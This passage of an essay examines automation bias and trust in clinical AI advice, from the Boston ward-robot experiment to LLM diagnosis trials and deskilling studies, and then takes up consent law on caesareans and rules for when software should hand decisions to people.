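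Participants' trust depended on the quality of the advice and hardly at all on whether it came from a robot or a computer. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at 5.17 after good advice and 3.22 after bad advice, but at 4.22 for the robot and 4.16 for the computer. They did like the robot more, and found it, for example, more sociable and more like a possible friend.

The quality of the advice also affected their opinion of the robot less than their opinion of the computer, on questions about whether the system was deceptive, whether they were suspicious of it and whether it provided security. Gombolay and colleagues welcome this as tolerance of errors, since any robot will sometimes be wrong. But a nurse whose opinion of a robot barely changes when it gives bad advice may be slow to stop following it.

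### Did the robot's body help?

Gombolay and colleagues conclude that the robot's body helped participants adjust when the quality of the advice changed. They compared how often participants accepted bad suggestions in the second game, after one game of bad advice, and in the third, after two games of good advice. With the computer, participants accepted 4 of 60 bad suggestions in the second game (6.7%) and 9 of 51 in the third (17.6%). With the robot, they accepted 5 of 52 (9.6%) and 7 of 49 (14.3%, although the paper's text gives 16.0%). The researchers report that the increase was significant for the computer (z = 1.793, p = 0.036) but not for the robot (p = 0.461).

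This evidence is weaker than it looks because the p-value of 0.036 is one-sided, which ignores the possibility of a decrease. The researchers used two-sided tests for their main comparisons, and the robot's p-value of 0.461 also seems to be two-sided. The two-sided p-value for the computer is 0.073, above the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

The test also treats every answer as independent, although each person gave eight or nine answers per game. The 51 answers in the third game must have come from only about six people, so one or two careless participants could account for most of the nine errors. If differences between people explain a tenth of the variation in answers, the design effect is about 1.75 and the p-value rises to roughly 0.18. The comparison is also between different people, because those who received bad advice in the second game received good advice in the third.

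Even if the error rate rose significantly with the computer but not with the robot, that wouldn't show that the two increases differ. The rate rose by 11.0 percentage points with the computer and 4.7 with the robot. The difference is 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 24, and allowing for repeated answers would widen the interval. The researchers also report that the computer's error rate after a change was the highest of the four they compared (p = 0.002), but this doesn't test whether the increase was smaller with the robot. They first published the experiment with 17 participants and found stronger evidence for the effect after adding seven more, which makes a false positive more likely unless they had planned the addition.

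A simpler explanation is that participants needed some time to work out how good the advice was. For those who had bad advice in the second game, it was their second game with bad advice. For those who had it in the third, it was their first. Regrouping the published counts in this way gives a clear pattern:

| | First game with that kind of advice | Second game with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad advice wrongly accepted | 30 of 199 (15%) | 17 of 219 (8%) |
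| Good advice wrongly rejected | 31 of 203 (15%) | 16 of 208 (8%) |

Participants who received bad advice from the start accepted 14% of it in their first game. Those who received it after two games of good advice accepted a similar share, 16%. In the first game with bad advice, participants accepted 16 of 100 bad suggestions from the robot and 14 of 99 from the computer, so the experiment provides little evidence that the robot's body helped or did harm.

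### Robots that people followed too readily

In other experiments, people have followed robots much less critically. Gombolay and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people during a mock building fire. Everyone followed it, even when it took an unsafe route or appeared to malfunction. Gombolay and colleagues also mention experiments in which people complied more with unusual requests from a robot in the room than from a video of one, and ate less after a physical robot gave them health advice.

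Gombolay and colleagues suggest that experts may be less susceptible to a robot's influence. This is plausible, since the doctors and nurses knew the ward and could compare each suggestion with the board, while someone escaping from a fire may have little to rely on except the robot. But the experiments also differ in the task, the urgency and how obvious the mistakes were. The Boston experiment didn't test the advice on novices, so it can't show that expertise made the difference.

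In an online study, *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 members of the public a video in which a health robot told its user to take medication at 4 pm, although the user remembered 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. Of the 35 who thought the robot was probably at fault, 16 still chose its time.

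Some participants saw a transparent robot that explained itself and showed its records, and some saw a friendlier one that used gestures and recalled earlier conversations. Neither version significantly changed what people decided, but the explanations changed whom they blamed. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot thought the user had made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who saw the transparent one. The participants only imagined taking the medication. The study also didn't compare the robot with an ordinary computer, so it provides no evidence about the effect of a robot's body.

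### When bad advice is rare

Half of the advice in the Boston experiment was bad, which would be intolerable on a real ward. If only 20 suggestions in 1,000 were bad and nurses responded to the robot as the participants did, they would accept two or three bad suggestions (20 × 0.127) and refuse about 94 good ones (980 × 0.096). At the higher error rates from participants' first game with each kind of advice, nurses would accept three bad suggestions and refuse about 150 good ones.

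If the nurses reviewed all 1,000 suggestions, they would stop about 17 bad ones but also reject 94 good ones. Even without counting the nurses' time, this is worthwhile only if accepting a bad suggestion does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is surely true for some assignments, but probably not for many others.

However, nurses would probably behave differently if errors were rare. Participants heard about nine suggestions in a game that simulated roughly four hours, or about 26 in a 12-hour shift. If 2% were bad, a nurse would get a bad one about every second shift. After a week of checks that found nothing, she would have good reason to spend the time on something else.

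Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in 2010 as problems of how people allocate attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. If the nurse accepted half of the suggestions without checking them and treated the rest as before, she would accept about 11 of the 20 bad ones instead of two or three. INFANT had the opposite problem, with so many alerts that staff may have stopped taking them seriously.

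Some evidence counters this worry. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Of the 5,264 predictions the software displayed, 120 (2.3%) were wrong. In 12 cases, a pathologist's error met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is one for every ten wrong predictions, close to the rate at which the Boston participants accepted bad advice, although errors were far rarer. But pathologists may check more carefully in a trial than in routine work.

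Errors that are hard to spot may be a bigger problem than rare ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. All of the first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

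Errors were about 13 times as common in those 40 mammograms as in the lung trial, yet the radiologists seem to have been misled far more often. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured harm differently. Still, a wrong mammogram rating is more plausible than a suggestion to use an occupied room. A resource nurse is most likely to be misled by suggestions that look sensible on the whiteboard.

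### Wrong advice in diagnosis

Most recent experiments on automation bias have tested doctors with large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for half of the doctors.

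The doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the doctors who read them, and only in the three altered cases (half the total), those doctors lost about 40 percentage points on those cases (14 / 0.5 / 0.7).

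However, not all of this loss is harm from bad advice. The other group had error-free advice, which presumably raised their scores, and no group worked without advice. If a doctor would have missed a diagnosis on her own and also misses it after bad advice, the advice has done no harm, but her miss is still counted in the loss.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem. They asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the software's answer with its sources and could change their minds. This let the researchers measure dependence only in cases where the advice could make a difference:

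share of good advice adopted = good advice adopted / cases where the doctor was wrong and the software right

share of bad advice resisted = correct answers kept / cases where the doctor was right and the software wrong

The doctors adopted good advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted bad advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). In the other 17, they gave up a correct answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the software did much more good than harm. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not see that when doctors had the correct answer and the software gave bad advice, they followed it about a third of the time.

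Clinicians can also do harm by refusing good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 didn't diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well alone. The doctors with access must have rejected some of its good advice, or never asked the questions that would have produced it.

Doctors may not notice when they are relying too much on the software. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians who used decision support to diagnose autism were right 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They seemed slightly more confident with the software (p = 0.058), but their confidence didn't match the software's accuracy. So a rule such as "check the advice when you feel unsure" would miss many of the software's errors.

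These experiments used test cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the two sets of notes would still look alike if doctors had accepted a few bad suggestions among thousands of ordinary notes.

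### Loss of skill

A clinician can refuse bad advice only if she can do the task herself. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three ways software could undermine that ability. Deskilling means losing a skill. Never-skilling means that a trainee doesn't develop the skill because the software does the work she would have learned it from. Mis-skilling means learning the software's mistakes. A new resource nurse who accepted the robot's suggestions for a year might never learn to plan a busy floor, or might learn to put women with heart problems in the wrong room.

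The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes helped by software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a Polish study of doctors who worked both with and without such software. When they worked without it, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

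A Norwegian trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With software | After | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
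| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both confidence intervals. The studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian results make a loss of that size look unlikely after a similar period of use. A smaller loss is still possible. Most of the doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations, which may be too few for a skill to fade. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using it.

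The trial is also relevant to the idea of using the Boston robot to teach new staff. The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the software, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, they showed no clear improvement afterwards. A nurse might learn more from a robot that explained its suggestions, or one that let her choose first and then showed her what it would have chosen. No one seems to have tested whether resource nurses gain or lose skill by using such a system.

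### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians who answer before seeing the machine's answer have to examine the evidence at least once, but this doesn't prevent automation bias. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, then abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

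*AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that included two orders: doctors judging the case before seeing the advice, and doctors seeing the advice first. Doctors diagnosed better with either order than with conventional resources, so the trial doesn't give hospitals a strong reason to insist that doctors judge first.

The method also takes time. A resource nurse who has to enter her own choice before she hears the robot's has already done the work that the robot was meant to save. A decision about a caesarean can usually wait an extra minute, and recording the obstetrician's opinion first would also let the hospital calculate how often the software changed her mind and whether the change was for the better, which it can't do from a record of accepted advice.

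### Showing uncertainty

Software could show how likely each suggestion is to be right, so that clinicians know which ones to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this idea with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy score and a traffic light. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

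This gain is useful, but hospitals may see a smaller one. Three other language models rated each case, and the average of their ratings was its score. The researchers had planted the errors, and another model can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake it would have made itself. If all the models had learned the same wrong fact, the traffic light would still be green. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

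An obvious measure of the Boston software's confidence would be the margin between its top-ranked assignment and the next one. That margin measures how consistently experts preferred such assignments. It would not have helped with the cardiac room, because the margin could be wide even when the software lacked the one fact that mattered.

### Giving reasons

Explanations help if they let the clinician find a mistake, but they can also make a mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no advice. A diagnosis without reasoning improved accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither result was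 statistically significant.

Some of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list (counting only the top answer). When the researchers allowed for time taken and text length, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no advice fell to 4.6 points.

Chanda and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to follow advice when they thought a cited source supported it, even when the advice was wrong. When doctors had initially been wrong, they adopted the correct answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% if they saw no support. When they had initially been right, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported an incorrect one, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. These numbers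 are small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But the results fit an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not undo the effect.

A reason for the software's advice is most useful when the clinician can check it against another source. If the robot recommends a nurse, Alice, because she has only one patient, the resource nurse can check the whiteboard. She might also notice that the explanation doesn't mention the heart condition of the patient who needs a nurse. An explanation such as "experts usually prefer this assignment" might persuade her even though she can't check it.

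### Training with planted errors

General courses on AI don't seem to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken one and the inserted errors still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. A more direct approach is to let clinicians practise with software that is sometimes wrong and then show them what they missed. Medical schools have started trying practical exercises on automation bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

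The Boston experiment provides weak evidence that practice helps people reject bad advice. Participants wrongly accepted 15% of bad suggestions in their first game with bad advice and 8% in their second, although nobody told them the advice was bad. But they may only have realised that nearly all the advice in those games was wrong, which wouldn't help them find one bad suggestion among 50 good ones.

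A hospital could use the simulated ward for this training without putting patients at risk. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, such as an assignment that ignores a piece of equipment. Nurses already catch assignments to occupied rooms, so practicing on those would teach them little. If half of the suggestions in training are bad, nurses may learn to distrust the software and refuse good advice on the ward. If only one in 50 is bad, a nurse would have to work through 500 suggestions to see ten errors. One compromise is to start with frequent errors, so that nurses learn to recognize them, and then make them rarer. The trainers should count refusals of good advice as well as acceptances of bad advice, because a course that made nurses refuse everything would get a perfect score if only the acceptances were counted.

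## Who has the authority to decide

The resource nurse, the obstetrician and the woman in labour each have authority over a different decision. The resource nurse can assign the woman a room. The obstetrician can recommend a caesarean, but only the woman can consent to it. She can refuse one even if every doctor on the ward recommends it, but she can't make a doctor perform one that the doctor considers inappropriate.

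Software has no authority over any of this unless a hospital gives it some. A hospital can give software only the authority that the hospital itself has, so it could let software assign rooms but not consent to surgery.

### The right to refuse

The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which tends to make babies large, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, believing that most diabetic women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that this wasn't in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen severely injured the baby.

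In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risks of the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The chance of a lasting injury to Montgomery's baby was small (about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm, and much less for anything worse), but the court held that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material.

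They also separated two jobs that doctors had tended to treat as one. Working out the risks takes medical skill, but the patient decides which of them to take, and she may have non-medical reasons. Lady Hale applied this to childbirth. A woman may value a vaginal birth enough to accept risks to herself and her baby, and doctors must respect her choice unless she lacks the legal capacity to make it.

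English hospitals still ask judges to authorise caesareans, but on the ground that the woman can't decide for herself. In *King’s College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v RKG & Anor*, Mrs Justice Theis considered an application by two hospital trusts for a planned caesarean on 3 August 2026. The trusts asked the judge to declare first that the woman lacked capacity to decide about her obstetric care, and then that the operation was in her best interests. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *An “Avoiding Restraint” Plan for a 17-year-old facing caesarean section* (2026) describes a hearing about how to avoid situations in which staff might have to restrain a teenager. She is under 18, so her case is a poor guide to the rights of an adult with capacity.

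American professional bodies take much the same view as Lady Hale. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) acknowledges in *Refusal of Medically Recommended Treatment During Pregnancy* (2016) that an obstetrician's duty to respect a woman's autonomy may conflict with the wish to do the best for the fetus. Pregnancy Justice's *Medical Public Health Statements 2023* (2023), a collection by an advocacy group, quotes the college's position that a pregnant patient who can make decisions has the same right as anyone else to refuse treatment, even treatment that would keep her alive. The American Medical Association (1990) considered a policy that would allow a court to intervene only if the treatment would clearly prevent serious, irreversible harm to the fetus, carried little or no risk to the woman and barely intruded on her body, but a caesarean does not meet the last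 two conditions.

### Women whom American courts overruled

American courts haven't always followed the doctors' organisations. In a ProPublica investigation, *They Didn’t Want to Have C-Sections*, Yurkanin and Maney (2026) trace court-ordered caesareans to a Georgia case in the early 1980s. In 1987, a judge in Washington, DC, approved surgery on a pregnant woman who was dying of cancer and had not consented, but a higher court later reversed the ruling. An Illinois court refused to order a caesarean in 1993, and the US Supreme Court declined to consider the question the following year, so the law still varies from state to state.

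Florida courts have gone furthest in overriding pregnant women's decisions. Laura Pemberton left a Tallahassee hospital to avoid a caesarean, and a judge sent law enforcement officers to bring her back and ordered the operation. She sued and lost in 1999. In 2009, the same hospital got a court order to keep Samantha Burton there at 25 weeks of pregnancy and give her any treatment doctors thought necessary to save the fetus. She had an emergency caesarean, and the baby was stillborn. An appeals court later found that the judge should have made the hospital prove that the fetus could survive outside the womb, but it didn't rule out overriding women's decisions when a hospital can prove this.

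The most recent caesareans that ProPublica describes also took place in Florida. Brianna Bennett, in 2023, and Cherise Doyley, in 2024, each wanted a vaginal birth after three previous caesareans. Their hospitals took them to court by video while they were in labour, and the judge in Bennett's case ordered a caesarean.

Doyley's hearing is better documented, because reporters obtained the recording. According to ProPublica's *She Was in Labor at a Florida Hospital*, she asked for a lawyer or a patient advocate and got neither. Doctors testified at length about the danger that her womb would tear along the old scars, which could kill her and the baby. The court heard much less about the dangers of a fourth caesarean, although she had bled heavily after an earlier one. She couldn't explain her reasons until the judge unmuted her. He allowed the hospital to operate without her consent in an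 emergency, but didn't order an immediate caesarean. The hospital operated that night, after the baby's heart rate dropped for several minutes.

Doyley considers the order pointless. She says in Correio Braziliense's *Mulher em trabalho de parto é colocada em audiência pelo Zoom* (2026), a BBC report in Portuguese, that she had already told the court she would accept a caesarean if she or the baby were in danger. The state attorney's office told the BBC that the court had found a caesarean necessary, a stronger finding than the one in ProPublica's account of the recording.

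### When consent isn't free

Staff can also take the decision away from a woman without a court order, by pressing her until she gives in or carrying on after she has changed her mind. ProPublica cites surveys in which more than 10% of women felt that doctors had pressured them into caesareans or other procedures.

*Coerced vaginal exams held by Australian court to amount to battery* (2026), by Birthrights, a British charity that campaigns for rights in childbirth, reports a ruling that coerced vaginal examinations were both battery and negligence. The case is apparently *Gawthrop v Bendigo Health*, which the Supreme Court of Victoria decided in March 2026. Hart's *A significant judgment on consent* notes that the case deals with how pressure affects a person's ability to choose.

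The Mississippi Supreme Court was less protective in August 2026. Shani Brown had signed a general consent form when she arrived at the hospital. During the birth she told her doctor not to cut her, but the doctor did so anyway. According to Mississippi Today's *Mississippi Supreme Court raises bar for patients to sue*, the court treated the whole birth as the procedure she had consented to. A woman who withdraws consent partway through must therefore also show, through an expert witness, that it was medically feasible to stop. If a Mississippi hospital added "use of AI decision support" to its admission form, nearly everyone would probably sign it, but few would be giving informed consent.

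### What to tell her about the software

*Montgomery* dealt with the risks of treatment, not with how a doctor forms an opinion, so it doesn't clearly require an obstetrician to mention software. Doctors don't list every textbook and instrument behind their advice, and a woman in labour has little use for an explanation of neural networks. The court warned against bombarding patients with technical information and accepted that a patient may choose not to hear about risks at all.

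The test of what is material still suggests a sensible rule. An obstetrician should mention the software if a reasonable woman would give the advice more or less weight because of it. That would usually be so in these situations:

- The software's output is the main reason for recommending the operation.
- The software and the obstetrician disagree.
- Researchers haven't tested the software on women like her, for example women expecting twins.
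- The number doesn't mean what it seems to mean. She could easily take a 70% chance of a caesarean for a 70% chance that she needs one.

She doesn't need to know that software suggested her room, unless the suggestion affects her care or she asks.

Tome and colleagues found that midwives and doctors who tried Fit4Labour, the Oxford tool that scores the risk to the baby, disagreed about what would happen if they shared its estimates with women. Some thought this would make more women ask for caesareans. Staff in Buckinghamshire expected fewer requests, because many women wrongly assume that surgery is safer. Others thought it would make care less paternalistic. Nobody has tested these predictions, but under *Montgomery* they matter little to whether clinicians should disclose a risk. Montgomery's obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she feared that women would ask for caesareans, and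 the court held that this fear did not justify her silence.

Professional and campaigning groups mostly want software to stay in a supporting role. ACOG's *Informed consent and shared decision making in obstetrics and gynecology* accepts that decision aids can help patients understand risks, but says they must complement the obstetrician's discussion with the patient, not replace it. In The Swaddle, Anastasia Topalidou and Soo Downe, a professor of midwifery, want AI to aid birth professionals and women, not to be "the ultimate decision maker". They stress that companionship and emotional support also improve birth outcomes.

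AIMS, a British charity for people who use maternity services, is more sceptical. Gemma McKenzie, who summarised the INFANT trial by Brocklehurst and colleagues for the AIMS journal, criticised the researchers for adding one technology to another when neither had improved outcomes. She suggested more midwives, better training, and continuity of care, in which a woman sees the same midwives throughout. The trial supports her criticism of the alerts, but it didn't test her alternatives. None of these groups says what a woman should be told about the software behind a recommendation.

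### The argument from accuracy

All of this leaves the decision with people even if a machine would get it right more often. Someone who objects to that could argue as follows:

1. The software predicts outcomes more accurately than the obstetrician.
2. It does so for this woman, and not just on average.
3. It predicts what would happen both with and without the operation.
4. The people in the room know nothing important that the software doesn't.
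5. Anyone who knew the likely outcomes would know which option was best.
6. Whoever is most likely to choose the best option should decide.

So the software should decide.

Software could quite plausibly make better predictions than obstetricians, at least from the heart trace. The clinicians in Ben M'Barek and colleagues' study did only slightly better than guessing, and software doesn't have to be very good to beat that. Clinicians at a bedside, however, have more information than the trace.

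Software that is more accurate than an obstetrician on average may be less accurate for a particular woman. Suppose the software is right for 92% of 900 women who have never had a caesarean and 60% of 100 women who have, while the obstetrician is right for 85% of both groups. Overall, the software is right for 888 women and the obstetrician for 850. But for a woman who has had a caesarean, the obstetrician's prediction is much more likely to be right.

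Existing software mostly forecasts what happens under usual care, not what would happen with and without a caesarean. A program could predict very accurately which patients will have caesareans and still not help decide whether a particular patient should have one.

People in the room usually have information that the software lacks. Tome and colleagues' participants pointed out that Fit4Labour had no questions about whether the baby had been moving less or whether the woman had had a stillbirth before, both of which a midwife would know. However, clinicians also see exceptions where there are none, and the trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone suggests that they discard a lot of good advice. A hospital could ask anyone who overrules the software to name the fact it was missing. "She hasn't felt the baby move since noon" is a good reason. A bad feeling is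 a weaker one, though it still has some value if it comes from an experienced midwife.

### Whose values?

Knowing the likely outcomes isn't enough to choose between them, because people weigh them differently. Suppose a woman has had three caesareans. Let r be the chance that her womb tears if she labours, and c the chance that another caesarean leads to complications that put her back in hospital. Leaving aside the chance that labour ends in surgery anyway, she should prefer labour if:

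r × (badness of a tear) < c × (badness of the complications)

If r is 2% and c is 30%, labour is the better choice for her as long as she considers a tear less than 15 times as bad as the complications. If r is 10%, that threshold falls to three times.

Estimates of r vary widely. ProPublica cites studies of labour after earlier caesareans that found tears in 0.15% to 2.3% of cases. Luis Martín Rodríguez Ortegón, a gynaecologist who wasn't involved in Doyley's care, told the BBC that the data are less precise after three caesareans, and that some people put the risk as high as 10%. Accurate software that could narrow this range for one woman would help her more than a recommendation would. But hospital records don't include how many times worse she considers a tear. Doyley had spent weeks away from her newborn babies after earlier operations, and feared that her children would go into foster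 care if she died. Software that recommends one option has to assume a value for this ratio, usually one that the developer chose or that obstetricians' past decisions imply.

This is harder because a tear can kill the baby as well as the mother. A supporter of the Florida rulings would say that a mother may accept risks for herself but not for someone else. This is a serious argument, and it would be stronger if software could identify the babies in danger with near certainty. The law professor Lois Shepherd replies, in ProPublica's investigation, that there are no other cases in which one person's body may be invaded to save another's life. A father, for example, can refuse to donate bone marrow to his dying child, no matter how good the match or how accurate the prognosis.

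The argument also assumes that being the best judge of a question gives someone the right to settle it. That is reasonable for deciding which of two rooms to clean first, but not for surgery. A surgeon who had never made a mistake would still need her patients' consent, and her record would only give them a good reason to listen to her. So even if the software met every other condition, it would follow only that the woman should hear its prediction and take it seriously.

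### Do people and machines do better together?

A common compromise is to let software advise and a person decide, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were largest in tasks where people had to choose between options and in tasks where the AI alone did better than people. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

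Many of these experiments weren't medical, but later medical studies show a similar pattern. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors answered 82.6% of dermatology questions correctly with the software's help. Judging from the researchers' counts, the software alone was right on 14 of the 16 questions, or 87.5%. Its advice helped the doctors a lot, but they would have scored higher by copying it. The pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells did slightly worse with AI than alone.

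In INFANT, the largest test of staff working with software alerts on labour wards, staff with the alerts did no better than staff without them. No trial seems to have compared either group with software acting alone, and hospitals would probably not agree to one.

These results suggest that a human veto doesn't always make a system safer. If a question has a right answer and software is clearly better at finding it, each override is more likely to do harm than good. But the experiments measure who finds the right answer, which researchers can look up for quiz questions and tissue samples. The right choice between labour and a caesarean depends partly on what the woman wants.

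### Letting software assign rooms

Routine room assignment is the best candidate for a decision that software could make alone. These decisions are very frequent, most are easy to undo, and nobody has a right over them comparable to a woman's right over her body. A resource nurse who reviews every suggestion has less attention for patients. If bad suggestions are rare, she may also reject several good ones for every bad one she stops. The hospital might do better to let the software assign rooms and have her handle the exceptions.

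One argument against automatic assignment is that nobody has shown that the software makes good assignments, and if it had learned a bad pattern, an automatic system would apply it without anyone noticing. A nurse who no longer makes the ordinary assignments may also lose track of what is happening on the floor and be less able to take over when the software fails.

Another reply is that staff assignments matter to patients in ways a scheduler can't detect, even when they look routine on a whiteboard. During the hearing, Doyley asked for a Black nurse or doctor, because most of the people arguing for the operation were white. She also didn't want anyone who had taken part in the hearing to operate on her.

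These are good reasons to start small. A hospital could first let software assign beds on the postnatal ward, where a mistake usually means a short walk, and compare delays and complaints with those on a similar ward. Staff would need to be able to reverse any assignment at once, and patients would need to be able to object. The resource nurse should continue for much longer to choose the nurse for a woman who is about to push, since a bad choice can do harm before anyone corrects it.

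### When the software should hand over a case

A system that makes some decisions by itself needs a rule for passing the rest to a person. The usual rule relies on confidence. The software estimates the chance that its choice is right, and hands over the case if that chance falls below a threshold. Ideally the threshold depends on the person too, because handing over is worthwhile only if:

(person's chance of being right − software's chance of being right) × harm from a mistake > cost of the person's time

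Here is an invented example with 1,000 room assignments.

| Type of assignment | Number | Software right | Resource nurse right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 800 | 784 (98%) | 752 (94%) |
| Crowded floor | 150 | 126 (84%) | 135 (90%) |
| Patient needs special equipment | 50 | 20 (40%) | 47 (94%) |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 934 |

The software and the nurse are about equally accurate overall. If the software handles the routine cases and passes the other 200 to the nurse, together they get 966 right (784 + 135 + 47). That roughly halves the mistakes, and the nurse reviews only one case in five.

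This works only if the software can identify its hard cases. The Boston software, which couldn't take the cardiac monitor into account, could have assigned high confidence to a bad room for a woman with a heart problem. If the software in the example classifies the 50 equipment cases as routine and keeps them, the total falls to 939, and most of the benefit disappears.

A hospital shouldn't rely only on the software's confidence to decide which cases go to a person. It could also list cases that always do, such as those where the woman has a heart condition, data are missing or the patient is unlike those in the training records. A nurse or a patient should be able to demand that a person take over as well. Staff can add to the list whenever they find a new kind of mistake, without waiting for the developer to retrain the software.

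Handovers also tend to arrive together, because a crowded floor makes the software unsure. The resource nurse is busy then too, and she may be right less than 90% of the time if ten cases reach her at once. The rule therefore has to specify what happens while a case waits. For room assignments, the safe default is usually to leave the patient where she is. No confidence threshold is high enough to let software go ahead with a caesarean without the patient's consent.

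### A disagreement at three in the morning

At 3 a.m., a small hospital's on-call obstetrician is asleep at home, half an hour away. The software that reads the baby's heart trace gives a red warning, but the labour nurse looks at the trace and thinks the baby is fine.

Neither the nurse nor the software can decide on a caesarean, so when the nurse's assessment differs from the software's, the question is whether to wake the obstetrician. The nurse should first check whether the monitor has picked up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's, a common cause of false red alerts in INFANT. She can take the woman's pulse at the wrist and compare it with the rate on the monitor. If the two match, she moves the sensor and checks again.

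If the signal does come from the baby, she should probably call even though she disagrees. Suppose a timely call prevents 100 times as much harm as a needless one causes. By the previous section's rule for accepting advice, she should call if the chance that the baby is in trouble is above about 1%. Even if only one alarm in 29 is correct, as estimated earlier for the network trained on 35,000 births, that chance is about 3%.

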